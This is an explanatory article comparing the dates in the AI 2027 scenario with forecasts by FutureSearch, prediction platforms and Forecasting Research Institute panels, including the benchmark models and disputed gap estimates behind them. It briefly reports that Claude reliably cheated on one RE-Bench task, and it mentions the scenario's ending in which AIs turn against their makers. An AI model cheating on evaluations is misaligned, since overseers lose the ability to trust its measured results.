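# AI 2027's Dates Compared with Estimates from Superforecasters, Forecasting Platforms and Expert Panels

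## What AI 2027 predicted and who else has forecast AI timelines

An AI timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach a stated level of ability, such as doing all the programming at an AI company or matching human experts at nearly every kind of mental work. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), published on 3 April 2025, is one of the best known. It is a month-by-month story of the next few years in which AI takes over AI research during 2027 and far exceeds human ability by the end of that year. Professional forecasters, expert panels and open prediction platforms have mostly given later dates for comparable events, some by a few years and some by decades.

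AI 2027 is a scenario from the AI Futures Project, a small non-profit led by Daniel Kokotajlo, who previously worked on governance research at OpenAI. He wrote the content with Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean, and the blogger Scott Alexander rewrote it in a livelier style. Most of the numbers on dates are in two technical supplements. One estimates when AI will take over coding, and the other estimates how fast AI will advance after that.

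### From superhuman coder to superintelligence

The story follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, whose competitors trail it by three to nine months. Through 2025 and 2026, its AI agents mostly get better at writing code. By early 2026 they speed up OpenBrain's progress on algorithms by 50%, so a week of work with AI achieves as much as a week and a half without it. AI 2027 calls this ratio, here 1.5, the AI R&D progress multiplier, and the story's events in 2027 depend on it.

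In AI 2027, the superhuman coder (SC) arrives in March 2027. This is roughly an AI that can do any coding task the company's best engineer can do, but much faster and more cheaply. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) requires that the company be able to use 5% of its computing budget to run 30 times as many AI agents as it has research engineers, with each agent finishing coding tasks 30 times faster than the best engineer. Coding here includes building and running experiments but not deciding which ones are worth running. The SC is therefore a narrow milestone, but it is also very demanding, because an AI that only equalled the best engineer at the same price would fall well short.

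The superhuman AI researcher (SAR) follows in August. It can do the whole job of the best human AI researcher, including choosing experiments, with the same thirtyfold advantages in speed and numbers. By November OpenBrain has a superintelligent AI researcher. The gap between it and the best human researcher is twice the gap between the best human researcher and a typical one at the company. Artificial superintelligence, an AI much better than the best human at every cognitive task, arrives in December.

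The nine months from coder to superintelligence come from a calculation in *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025). *Takeoff Forecast* first estimates how long each step would take human researchers with no help from AI and no extra hardware. It puts the step from SC to SAR at about four years, with a 15% chance that the first SC would already be an SAR. It then estimates that an SC would multiply the pace of algorithmic progress by 5 and an SAR by 25. If the multiplier rises from 5 to 25 during the step, four years of human work would take about four months. The later steps would take humans much longer, 19 years to reach the superintelligent researcher and another 95 to reach superintelligence, but the multipliers also rise, to 250 and then 2,000.

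Even by these estimates, the story reaches superintelligence somewhat early. Assuming a superhuman coder (SC) in March 2027, Kokotajlo and Lifland's median date for superintelligence was April 2028, four months later than in the story, and they could not rule out a wait of more than 70 years.

The scenario then splits into two endings. In one, OpenBrain keeps racing ahead with AIs that have turned against their makers, and almost everyone is dead by 2030. In the other, the company slows down for a few months and things go better. The early milestones have the same dates in both.

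### Why 2027 was not the authors' median

None of the scenario's authors thought in April 2025 that an SC was more likely than not by the end of 2027. The year was their mode, or close to it: the single most likely year. A median is the date with equal probability before and after it, and it can fall years later than the mode. Take an invented forecaster who spreads her probability like this:

| Year of arrival | Chance | Running total |
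|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 8% | 8% |
| 2027 | 18% | 26% |
| 2028 | 13% | 39% |
| 2029 | 9% | 48% |
| 2030 | 7% | 55% |
| 2031–2040 | 25% | 80% |
| After 2040 | 20% | 100% |

Her most likely year is 2027, but she gives it less than a 20% chance. Her median is 2030, the year her cumulative probability passes 50%. This distribution is right-skewed, which is natural for such a forecast because a technology can't arrive before today but can be late by any amount. AI 2027's own model is skewed in the same way. Lifland's median for one of its inputs, the time needed to make a capable coding AI fast and cheap enough, was about seven months, and his range ran from one month to 48.

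That range is an 80% interval, meaning the forecaster sees a 10% chance of a value below it and a 10% chance of one above. For the SC itself, Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic reported "all-things-considered" forecasts, which adjust a model's output for factors the model leaves out. Lifland's median was 2030, with an interval from 2026 to beyond 2050. Jurkovic, who worked on the timelines supplement but not on the scenario, had a median of 2028, with an interval from 2026 to 2040. An SC in 2029 would fall inside both intervals, so it would do little to show which forecaster had the better model.

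*AI 2027* gave its authors' median dates for the SC, which ranged from 2028 to 2030, and their modes, which ranged from 2027 to 2028. Some of them gave later dates for artificial general intelligence (AGI). *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, a January 2026 post by the AI Futures Project, lists April 2025 AGI medians of 2028 for Kokotajlo and 2031 for Lifland. AGI here means what the project elsewhere calls top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI), which is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

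The story is set in 2027 because that was Kokotajlo's median when the team began writing, Lifland explained in August 2026 on the AXRP podcast episode *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*. By publication his median had moved later, but shifting the plot by a year or two would have meant a great deal of rewriting. At the launch, in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Alexander suggested reading the scenario as roughly an 80th-percentile fast case, with about a one-in-five chance that events would move at least that quickly.

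The date in the title got more attention than the caveats. When the group published a new model at the end of 2025, several newspapers compared its output with the old 2027 date and reported a delay of several years. Some of that delay was real, but some came from comparing the old mode with a new figure much closer to a median. The group had by then added a note to the scenario's front page explaining the difference, and it conceded in January that it hadn't displayed its old medians very prominently.

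### Time horizons and RE-Bench

Both of the models behind the SC forecast start from work by METR, an organisation that tests how well AI systems carry out long tasks on their own. Its best-known measure is the time horizon. METR hires skilled professionals to attempt tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It then runs an AI agent on the same tasks and fits a curve relating the agent's chance of success to how long the task takes a human. The agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve gives a 50% chance of success. The 80% horizon is shorter because it requires more reliability.

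According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the hours in a time horizon measure how difficult a task is for people, not how long an AI can work unattended, and AI agents usually finish several times faster. The human testers have no prior context for each task, like a new hire, and the tasks have clear instructions and automatic scoring, which most office work lacks. A two-hour horizon therefore doesn't mean that the AI can do whatever a given employee does in two hours. Success also varies among tasks of similar length. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes, and on tasks of roughly that length it succeeded every time on a third of them, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

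To turn horizons into a date, a forecaster needs the current horizon, its doubling time, and the horizon that would amount to an SC. Lifland and Jurkovic started from an 80% horizon of 15 minutes in early 2025 and a doubling time of four and a half months. Jurkovic's median for the required horizon was a month and a half of working time, about ten doublings away, while Lifland's was ten years, about sixteen doublings away. At a steady pace, ten doublings take a little under four years and sixteen take about six, which points to the end of 2028 or to 2031. The model nevertheless gave both of them a median of 2027, because it also allowed for doublings getting shorter over time and for AI speeding up its own development. A month after publication, Lifland's corrected version of the model gave 2029.

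The second model begins with RE-Bench, a METR set of AI research engineering tasks such as writing training scripts or making code run faster. Each has a continuous score, so people and AIs can be compared on how much they improve a result in a given time. The median human score was 0.12 after two hours and 0.66 after eight, and the best AI in early 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, reached about 0.6 when researchers let it make many attempts and kept the best. Lifland and Jurkovic counted the benchmark as "saturated" at 1.5, a level that beats about 95% of the human attempts. (They used five of the seven tasks. They dropped one because luck played too large a part, and another because Claude reliably cheated on it.)

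An AI that saturates RE-Bench would still be some way from being an SC. The benchmark's tasks are small and well defined, with quick feedback, while a company's engineers work in enormous codebases and often have only a vague idea of what a finished project should look like. The forecasting model therefore adds up estimates of the time needed to close each of these gaps. Most of these estimates are educated guesses, as the authors say, and they are the part of the model that other forecasters have disputed most.

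### The other forecasters, and where Lifland fits

The word "superforecaster" comes from the Good Judgment Project, a team led by the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers that competed in a forecasting tournament run by IARPA, a US intelligence research agency, from 2011 to 2015. The team gave the name to the most accurate 2% or so of its volunteers, who tended to remain more accurate than the others in later years. The tournament's questions were mostly about geopolitics and economics and usually had an answer within about a year. The superforecasters' record is therefore good evidence of skill on short-range questions, but much weaker evidence that they can forecast a new technology ten or more years ahead.

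Anyone can take part in Metaculus, which combines its users' forecasts into a running community estimate, and Manifold, where people trade in play money. Around the time *AI 2027* came out, both platforms' probability distributions for the arrival of AGI peaked near the end of 2027 and had a median in 2031. These dates are much closer to *AI 2027*'s forecast than the usual comparisons suggest, though each platform has its own definition of AGI.

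The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) recruits its participants instead. In its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), superforecasters and subject experts made forecasts, debated them and then forecast again. Its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which began in 2025, repeatedly surveys experts, superforecasters and the American public. FRI's panels have produced some of the dates furthest in the future.

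Professional forecasters answer such questions for a living, often in small teams. Three of them, at the company FutureSearch, answered the SC question, and their combined median was 2033.

AI company insiders and outside forecasters do not fall on opposite sides of this debate. FutureSearch is a named co-author of the timelines supplement, and its later estimate appeared in the same table as Lifland's and Jurkovic's. Lifland has never been an AI company insider in the way Kokotajlo was. He helps lead Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a strong tournament record, and according to AI Futures Project's *About Us*, he ranks first on the all-time leaderboard of the RAND Forecasting Initiative.

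He also once held the kind of view that people now cite against him. In 2021 his median for "transformative" AI, a looser milestone, was around 2060, and he discounted short timelines because people who go into AI safety are inclined towards them. Then AI beat his expectations on two benchmarks, one of mathematics and one of general knowledge, and by July 2022 his median was 2050. By mid-2024 it was 2035, a change he attributes at least partly to spending time around people with shorter timelines. A critic could fairly cite that admission, but this history makes it hard to say that he never took the outside view seriously.

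Within the AI 2027 team, Lifland's AGI median was three years later than Kokotajlo's. Lifland also put his superhuman coder (SC) forecast later than his own model's output because he expected the model to contain mistakes he hadn't found. He wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (August 2026) that he was glad he had made this adjustment.

Kokotajlo's credentials rest largely on "What 2026 Looks Like", a 2021 blog post that anticipated much of the following years, including AI models that reason step by step and US controls on chip exports. Alexander, by then Kokotajlo's collaborator, called it almost entirely right but listed several misses, among them a wave of AI propaganda that never came. The post is impressive, but it is a single document, whereas a leaderboard ranking is based on many scored questions, although few of those were about anything like AGI.

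The authors' dates have since moved later, during 2025, and earlier again, in 2026, and their milestones have changed too. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) uses the automated coder (AC), a somewhat lower bar than the SC. A company with an AC would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using the AI for coding. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) returned to the SAR in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, with the simpler test of whether a company would prefer its AI researchers alone to a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. All of them now expected the SAR in 2027.

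Because the milestones differ, the dates below are comparable only within the same milestone.

| Source | Milestone | Date made | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo and colleagues, the scenario | SC | April 2025 | March 2027 (date in the story, not a median) |
| Jurkovic, in Lifland and Jurkovic | SC | April 2025 | 2028 |
| Lifland, in Lifland and Jurkovic | SC | April 2025 | 2030 |
| FutureSearch, in Lifland and Jurkovic | SC | April 2025 | 2033 |
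| Kokotajlo, in AI Futures Project | AGI (as TED-AI) | April 2025 | 2028 |
| Lifland, in AI Futures Project | AGI (as TED-AI) | April 2025 | 2031 |
| Metaculus and Manifold crowds | AGI (each platform's definition) | About April 2025 | 2031 |
| Kokotajlo, in AI Futures Project | AC | April 2026 | Mid-2028 |
| Lifland, in AI Futures Project | AC | April 2026 | Mid-2030 |
| Lifland and colleagues | SAR | November 2026 | 2027 ("likely", if nobody deliberately slows down) |

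## Professional forecasters at FutureSearch who reworked AI 2027's model

FutureSearch's estimate is the most directly comparable to AI 2027's dates because its forecasters used the same definition of a superhuman coder (SC) as Lifland and Jurkovic and ran the same model with their own numbers. The inputs are public, so readers can trace most of the difference between FutureSearch's median of 2033 and Lifland's and Jurkovic's medians.

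FutureSearch started in 2023, and its chief executive, Dan Schwarz, used to be chief technology officer of Metaculus. He and his colleagues used only AI 2027's benchmarks-and-gaps model, which starts from RE-Bench, and gave no estimate for its time-horizon model. Schwarz explained in *Superhuman Coding in AI 2027* that they liked the benchmarks-and-gaps model because it started from data and broke the problem into parts they could forecast separately. Lifland also gave this model much more weight than the other because it deals explicitly with the differences between test tasks and real work.

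### How the benchmarks-and-gaps model works

The first step is to estimate when an AI will saturate RE-Bench. Lifland and Jurkovic fitted an S-shaped curve to the record scores up to early 2025, assuming a ceiling of about 2.0. The curve reached the saturation score of 1.5 during 2026. They used this as a guide and chose their ranges by judgement. Lifland's 80% interval ran from September 2025 to January 2031, and Jurkovic's from August 2025 to November 2026. FutureSearch used the same interval as Lifland, so none of its disagreement with him comes from this step.

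An AI at that level could do well-specified research coding tasks that take a skilled person about eight hours and involve roughly 500 lines of code. The second step is to estimate how long AI would take to get from there to an SC. The model divides this progress into seven gaps, each ending in a milestone. Every milestone includes the ones before it, so AI has to reach them in order and the forecaster can add up the times. The medians below are in months of progress at the 2024 rate. If AI progress later runs twice that fast, a six-month gap takes three months.

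| Gap | What the AI can do at the end of it | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time horizon | Coding projects lasting several weeks, with clear instructions and tests | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
| Engineering complexity | The same in files that total more than 500,000 lines | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Feedback loops | The same from a vague description, with no tests supplied | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
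| Parallel projects | Several projects whose code has to work together | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
| Specialization | The actual projects of an AI company | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Cost and speed | All this with 30 times as many agents as engineers, each 30 times faster | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
| Other difficulties | Whatever else an SC needs | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |
| **Sum** | | **42.5** | **32.6** | **74.6** |

Lifland's figure for the first gap shows how the forecasters built these numbers. He expected an AI that had just saturated RE-Bench to have an 80% time horizon of between half an hour and 15 hours, with a median of about 2.7 hours. To pass the first milestone, it would need a horizon of about 90 hours. That is five doublings, which would take 15 months at his median doubling time of three months. His simulation, which drew from the full range of each input, gave 18 months.

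The third step turns these months into dates. Lifland and Jurkovic assumed that by the time an AI saturated RE-Bench, AI help would be making algorithmic progress 5% to 60% faster than in 2024. An SC would multiply it by 8.5 in Lifland's view and by 5.5 in Jurkovic's, with the speed rising exponentially in between. They counted algorithms as half of AI progress and computing power as the other half. Working in the opposite direction, they expected the human research workforce to grow more slowly from about 2028, and computing power from 2029. Finally, they subtracted between a week and six months, because AI companies have stronger models internally than the ones they have released. (The code exaggerated the early speedups, as the authors later found, and *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) replaced this model altogether.)

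FutureSearch's total is 74.6 months, 32 months longer than Lifland's 42.5. Both used the same interval for RE-Bench, and its median falls around the end of 2026 if the count starts in early 2025. Adding Lifland's total to that date gives mid-2030, and adding FutureSearch's gives early 2033. The model's medians were more than a year earlier than these sums, at December 2028 for Lifland and January 2032 for FutureSearch, mainly because of the assumed speedups.

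The sum of the seven medians, 42.5 months, is only a rough guide to the median of the sum. Lifland's 80% interval for the feedback gap runs from 0.8 to 45 months, with a median of 6 months but a mean of about 21, because the slow cases are much slower. The simulation draws a value for every gap and adds them up. If the draws were independent, about half of the runs would include at least one gap from the slowest tenth of its range, and the median total would be well above 42.5 months. If all seven gaps were always equally fast or slow relative to their ranges, the median total would be exactly 42.5 months. The model uses a correlation of 0.7, since whatever makes one of these abilities hard to develop will probably make the others hard too, so its median total is between these two results.

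FutureSearch estimated 12.7 months for the time-horizon gap, which was shorter than the other estimates. The slow end of its interval was four years, compared with twelve for Lifland. Its forecasters were therefore no more sceptical than Lifland of METR's trend, the best-measured part of the model, but they were much more sceptical about what the trend leaves out. They estimated 62 months for the other six gaps combined, compared with Lifland's 24.5, and nearly all of that difference comes from feedback, large codebases, cost and speed, and unknown difficulties.

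### The four gaps in dispute

The biggest disagreement was about working without outside feedback, where FutureSearch's median was 18.3 months, Lifland's 6 and Jurkovic's 3. An AI doing a RE-Bench task can check its score at any time, and AI agents did so 25 to 37 times an hour, compared with about three times for human experts. FutureSearch's forecasters thought that a good part of the agents' success depended on these checks, since the agents would adjust a few starting settings and keep whatever raised the score. An engineer at an AI company usually has no such score, and also has to satisfy dozens of people whose aims conflict, change over time and often go unstated. The forecasters expected an AI to need a good memory to cope with this.

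Schwarz added a rule of thumb. If a software task takes a person six months, he found it hard to imagine companies taking much less than six months to build an AI that can do it, because people would have to write the training examples or check the results. This argument is reasonable if people do have to do either, but much weaker if AI can check its own work.

Lifland replied that long projects already contain plenty of work without clear feedback. He argued that an AI that can complete a large project over several weeks must have learned to plan and correct its mistakes, and he expected those skills to carry over to vaguer tasks. On AXRP in 2026 he made a more general version of the argument, suggesting that going from a 100-year task to a 500-year task takes fewer new skills than going from a one-minute task to a five-minute one, because planning and error correction help with long tasks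 of every kind.

His six-month figure came from several rough guesses. He thought that losing the ability to make many attempts and keep the best would set AI back by 1 to 18 months. That loss is only part of what makes some tasks really hard to check, so he multiplied the delay by between 2 and 10. He then cut the result by at least half, because crossing the earlier gaps would already have solved much of the problem. He asked OpenAI's o3-mini to combine the ranges and accepted its answer of 0.8 to 45 months.

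Jurkovic looked for data in METR's ratings of how "messy" its tasks were, which partly reflect a lack of clear feedback. On tasks under an hour, AI's best results on the messier ones were about 15 months behind its results on the tidier ones, and on longer tasks they were about seven months behind. He settled on a much shorter lag of three months, which he justified partly by expecting training on easily checked tasks to generalize. Lifland admitted that progress on neat, easily scored benchmarks had repeatedly surprised him, while the real-world effect had been smaller than he expected. Schwarz quoted this in support of his own view. I think that was fair, because given what was known in April 2025, FutureSearch's longer estimate was at least as well supported as the shorter ones.

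FutureSearch estimated that the step to large codebases would take 11 months, while each of the others estimated three. The milestone requires changing 20,000 lines in files that total 500,000, up from 10,000 lines in files that total 20,000. Lifland assumed that code size grows with the time horizon. He counted the step as roughly a fourfold increase in scale, or two doublings, which would take six months. He then halved that because nothing else about the task would get harder. FutureSearch's forecasters thought that changes of this size differed in kind from smaller ones, and they had little confidence in a trend with so few data points. Companies might first have to create artificial examples of good large changes to train on, which could be very slow. The forecasters were also unsure how much harder it is to find and fix faults in a huge existing program than to write a new one.

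For the gap in cost and speed, Lifland started from figures by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends. They showed that the price of reaching a given benchmark score had fallen 9- to 900-fold a year, with a median of 50-fold. On RE-Bench the cost had dropped about tenfold in four months, although he thought that was unusually fast. His median for the gap was 6.9 months. FutureSearch's forecasters doubted that such trends would last, and Schwarz wrote that they expected prices to fall about tenfold a year. At that rate a thirtyfold cut would take nearly 18 months, longer than their median of 13.5, so they must have given some weight to faster trends.

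Jurkovic also read the price data as showing a fall of about tenfold a year, but his median for the gap was only six months. He thought companies might keep costs low throughout, so the first AI with an SC's skills could already be cheap. The dispute was therefore partly about how expensive that first system would be. In December 2025 Lifland corrected a mistake in his own reasoning about the gap and got 0.7 to 1.9 years, or about 8 to 23 months. FutureSearch's 13.5 months is inside that range, and Lifland's original 6.9 months is below it.

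The last gap is an allowance for unforeseen difficulties. FutureSearch's median was 14.7 months, compared with 5.5 and 3 for Lifland and Jurkovic. Its reasons are hard to assess because the supplement, apparently by mistake, repeats FutureSearch's text on feedback under this heading, leaving only a short explanation from Schwarz. He expected AI agents to have trouble communicating with each other. Even after a person has chosen the project, a team of agents has to pick an approach, divide up the work and fit the pieces together. This seems slightly inconsistent with FutureSearch's estimate of just two months for parallel projects, although one AI working across several codebases is not the same as many AIs sharing a job. Lifland and Jurkovic gave no detailed argument for their smaller allowances. On parallel projects, Lifland thought an AI capable of very long tasks would already have most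 of the skills it needed.

### From the model's date to an overall forecast

All three sets of forecasts put the SC later once the forecasters had allowed for things outside the model.

| Forecaster | Model median (80% interval) | All-things-considered median (80% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland | 2028 (2025 to after 2050) | 2030 (2026 to after 2050) |
| Jurkovic | 2027 (2025 to 2044) | 2028 (2026 to 2040) |
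| FutureSearch | 2032 (2026 to after 2050) | 2033 (2027 to after 2050) |

Schwarz described FutureSearch's adjustment as about a year, though the move from January 2032 to November 2033 is closer to two. He gave three reasons for the later date. Governments might intervene, or a crisis such as a Chinese invasion of Taiwan might disrupt the industry. A leading company might stumble, for example if OpenAI lost a lawsuit over its corporate structure. And the companies might not make superhuman coders their top priority. The model rules out the first by assuming that no government slows AI down and that supply chains keep working.

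The third reason was commercial incentives. Given how much OpenAI talked about consumer revenue, FutureSearch's forecasters doubted that many leading companies would spend most of their resources on AI for internal use. But AI 2027's scenario requires only one leading company to do this, and evidence that most are pursuing consumers does little to rule that out.

Only three forecasters contributed to the overall medians behind FutureSearch's 2033 date, and only two to the gap estimates, so one unusually cautious person could have moved the result by a year or more. *AI 2027* credits FutureSearch with independent forecasting, which is true of its numbers but less true of the framework behind them. According to FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* (2026), Kokotajlo and Lifland explained their models in person to the company's forecasters, who then adapted them. The forecasters kept the list of gaps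 and the RE-Bench date, and used the authors' code to test their assumptions. If RE-Bench was a poor place to start, or if the gaps don't add up in this way, FutureSearch's forecast has the same flaw as Lifland's.

The intervals also overlap almost completely, and even FutureSearch's forecasters saw about a 10% chance of an SC by some point in 2027.

### How FutureSearch's view has changed

In FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Six Months Later* (October 2025), Schwarz looked at whether the main AI companies were using their models to speed up their own research. He concluded that only Anthropic was heavily emphasizing this, through its coding agent Claude Code. OpenAI had built a rival agent but had moved strongly towards consumer products such as its video app, Sora. He saw no change at Google DeepMind, which had always invested in its developers' productivity, and he thought xAI and Meta were concentrating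 on consumer features. He also reasoned that Anthropic, as the most safety-conscious company, was the most likely to slow down if its models became dangerous.

Schwarz called this light evidence for the slower view, along with the fact that Kokotajlo, Lifland and Jurkovic had all moved their dates later since April. Their later dates were weak evidence even then, because they showed that other people had changed their opinions, not that an SC was further away. By April 2026, Kokotajlo and Lifland had both moved their dates back earlier by about a year and a half. Schwarz acknowledged that if an AI takeoff came in 2029 or 2032, the other authors would have been closer to the truth than FutureSearch. He added that his personal timeline was already shorter than his company's median.

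In April 2026 he moved his own forecast for the SC from 2032 to 2031, mostly in response to events that resembled the scenario. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious security flaws in operating systems and web browsers, an ability that arose from general improvements in coding and reasoning. Anthropic had limited access to the model to about 40 organisations. Most of his other examples concerned relations between AI companies and the US government. The examples are striking but have little to do with the seven gaps, for which he published no new estimates. The revised date is also one person's forecast, not a new FutureSearch aggregate.

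By mid-2026 Schwarz sounded even closer to AI 2027. In an interview, available as an edited transcript in The Transcript Desk's *AI Superforecasters Are Here*, he called its story "generally correct" and said his forecast of something like superintelligence around 2031 was roughly stable. But in April he had given 2031 as his date for the SC, a much earlier milestone. Either he expected everything after the SC to happen very quickly, or he was speaking loosely. He also said AI 2027's central idea had proved right: what matters most is how much AI helps researchers inside the leading companies. He thought Anthropic had pulled ahead for that reason, which weakens his earlier argument about commercial distractions.

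### What 2026 has shown about FutureSearch's reasons

AI has at least come close to the model's starting point. In METR's test logs, which AIMS Lab's *RE-Bench* compiles, Claude Opus 4.6 passed the RE-Bench tasks about 97% of the time, up from 62% for Claude Opus 4.5. A pass means matching the average score of people who had eight hours, which is much lower than the score of 1.5 that Lifland and Jurkovic counted as saturation. The result therefore doesn't show when saturation happened, but it is consistent with a date in or near 2026.

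FutureSearch's doubts about large codebases now look too strong. The best evidence is *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026), which describes trials by Redwood Research, an AI safety research group. Two of the trials were software projects that would each take a person between 3 and 30 years. With an hour or two of human guidance at the start and some reminders later, the AI did what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work on them. The code was low-quality, and the trials don't show whether AI can repair huge existing systems, which FutureSearch had asked about. Still, AI was handling very large programs less than a year after FutureSearch estimated that this gap alone would take 11 months to close, on top of the time needed to close the earlier gaps.

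The results on feedback are more mixed. In the Redwood trials, the AI could write its own tests and keep improving its program until it passed them. When checking success is easy and takes few resources, it therefore matters much less whether anyone supplies the tests, and Schwarz's six-month rule of thumb fails because people don't have to check each result. Redwood Research estimated that AI's 50% time horizon on such tasks, when they needed no new ideas, was about 20 times longer than on METR's tasks. On tasks picked at random from inside AI companies, it was one-half to one-third as long as on METR's. These estimates imply a 40- to 60-fold difference between easily checked coding and the everyday work that an SC would have to take over.

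Redwood found a weakness close to what FutureSearch's forecasters had worried about. AI still had poor judgement in many areas where results are hard to check, and this was improving much more slowly than its general ability to carry out tasks. In one trial, the AI had to improve a piece of AI research that was already well optimized. It made as much progress as a strong professional would in a few days to a little over a week, because it was bad at finding good ideas and deciding which to pursue. (An SC doesn't have to choose research directions, so some of this weakness matters more for later milestones.) Redwood nevertheless raised its probability of full automation of AI research by the end of 2028 from around 15% to just under 30%.

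There is less evidence on cost and speed. Redwood's estimates assume that the AI has about the same budget as a person doing the same work, far short of the thirtyfold advantages of an SC. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, from August, Kokotajlo estimated that AI was making coding at the leading companies about twice as fast, while Anthropic staff surveyed in April had reported an average fourfold gain. Both figures describe people working with AI, so they can't show directly how fast or cheap an AI would be on its own.

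Lifland has moved some way towards FutureSearch's view on unknown difficulties. He now lists data as a possible bottleneck, especially where companies can't fully rely on artificially generated training data, which was one of FutureSearch's reasons for expecting slow progress on large codebases. However, he makes a smaller allowance for undiscovered mistakes in his model than he did in 2025, because he trusts the new model more.

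Schwarz's first reason for forecasting a later date than the model's was government intervention, which has already happened. In February 2026 the US defense secretary designated Anthropic a supply chain risk after a dispute over how the military could use its models, and a judge later blocked the order. By the time of Schwarz's interview, the government had also restricted and then restored access to Anthropic's Claude Fable. Neither episode clearly slowed AI research inside the company. In April, Schwarz wrote that the obstacles FutureSearch had predicted all seemed very real, but he was no longer sure they would delay development by much.

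## Panels of superforecasters and experts run by the Forecasting Research Institute

FutureSearch's date of 2033 came from three people working within AI 2027's framework. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) has asked far more people about AGI, first in a 2022 tournament and since 2025 in a repeated survey, without asking them to adopt anyone's model. Their median dates are decades later than AI 2027's, but the superforecasters in the survey now expect AGI much sooner than those in the tournament did.

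### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) ran from June to October 2022. Philip Tetlock and Ezra Karger, an economist who is now FRI's research director, planned it because they couldn't find a systematic survey of how likely people thought various global catastrophes were. Its 169 participants were 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, according to the Forecasting Research Institute (2025). The experts worked on nuclear war, biological threats, AI or catastrophic risk in general, so many were not AI specialists.

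Karger described the format in *#200* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), an episode of the 80,000 Hours podcast. Participants first made forecasts alone. They then joined teams made up of only superforecasters or only experts, and revised their forecasts. Next, FRI merged the teams so that each included both groups. Finally, every team looked at the other teams' forecasts and had a last chance to revise. Participants explained their reasoning at each stage and wrote more than five million words in all.

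Nobody can score a forecast about 2100 for decades, so accuracy is hard to reward. FRI therefore paid bonuses to participants who wrote persuasive explanations and predicted other participants' forecasts well, according to *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. The bonuses give people a reason to think hard and to understand the other side. But they reward people for knowing what other participants believe, which is a good guide to the truth only if those participants are roughly right.

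### What the XPT's participants forecast about AGI

One question was whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom, known for his work on the dangers of advanced AI, would affirm by a given year that AGI existed. Hadshar, in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, reported these median probabilities:

| Group | Number of answers | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 27–32 | 1% | 20.5% | 74.8% |
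| All experts | 12–15 | 3% | 45.5% | 85% |
| AI experts only | 5 | 9% | 46% | 87% |

(Hadshar wrote the post with FRI. It swaps the total numbers of superforecasters and experts in the tournament, which doesn't affect these results.)

Very few participants gave a view on AGI, probably because each had to answer only a random selection of the 45 shorter-run questions, whereas everyone had to forecast the catastrophic risks. The AI experts' 9% for 2030 is the median of only five answers, so one more participant could have changed it a lot.

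Slightly more people answered a second question, about the date of "advanced AI", defined as a single system that could pass a two-hour Turing test against judges trying to identify it as a machine, answer questions across many fields, solve interview-level programming problems, and learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from at most 100 hours of play. The superforecasters' median was 2060, with a 90% interval from 2035 to 2120, so the median superforecaster saw about a 5% chance of such a system before 2035. The experts' median was 2046, with a 90% interval from 2029 to 2097.

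These forecasts are poor evidence against AI 2027 because they are so old. Participants stopped updating on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT and almost two and a half years before Kokotajlo and his colleagues published AI 2027. The forecasts are more useful as a record of what skilled forecasters believed at the time.

The forecasts are shaky even as a record of what participants believed, because the answers changed with the way FRI asked. After the tournament, between November 2022 and February 2023, FRI sent participants a survey with no payments for accuracy and no team discussion. The median probability of AGI by 2070 was 13% among 78 superforecasters and 25% among 59 experts. The survey defined AGI as cheap AI that could fully replace human labour, or an equally profound transformation. In the tournament, superforecasters had given a 20.5% chance that Bostrom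 would affirm by 2050 that AGI exists. The survey's definition is probably harder to meet, but the drop is still surprising because the survey question allowed twenty more years.

Some answers in the survey contradict each other. The median superforecaster gave a 3.8% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in a single year by 2070, but only a 3% chance that it would do so by 2100. The experts' figures were 16% and 10%. About 38% of superforecasters agreed that AGI would arise within 50 years, although only about 26% gave it even odds by 2070. Hadshar acknowledged that the forecasters' views appeared inconsistent. The estimates are therefore too imprecise to distinguish 20.5% from, say, 15% or 30%.

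Participants who gave earlier dates pointed to rapid recent progress and to scaling laws, the regular improvements that come from training larger models on more data. Those who gave later dates thought that AI would need new breakthroughs or run short of training data, and that the last steps toward AGI could be the hardest. They also mentioned deliberate slowdowns, economic downturns, the poor record of earlier AI forecasts, and the idea that we may live in a simulation in which nobody can build AGI.

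### Why discussion did not bring the two sides together

Months of discussion did bring the superforecasters closer to one another. The standard deviation of their answers to the Bostrom question fell by 42% over the tournament. The AI experts' standard deviation tripled, but there were only five of them, so one person changing their mind could explain the increase.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither group materially changed the other's views. They suggested that participants may have looked for evidence to confirm what they already believed, especially on questions about the distant future, where nobody would soon prove them wrong. They mainly studied the risk of catastrophe, so the finding applies less directly to AGI dates.

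The format can't have helped. Several participants who commented on FRI's announcement described slow exchanges in comment threads where most users were anonymous. One recalled often waiting more than a week for a reply and forgetting the details of the forecast in the meantime. Another had wanted to set up calls to understand disagreements.

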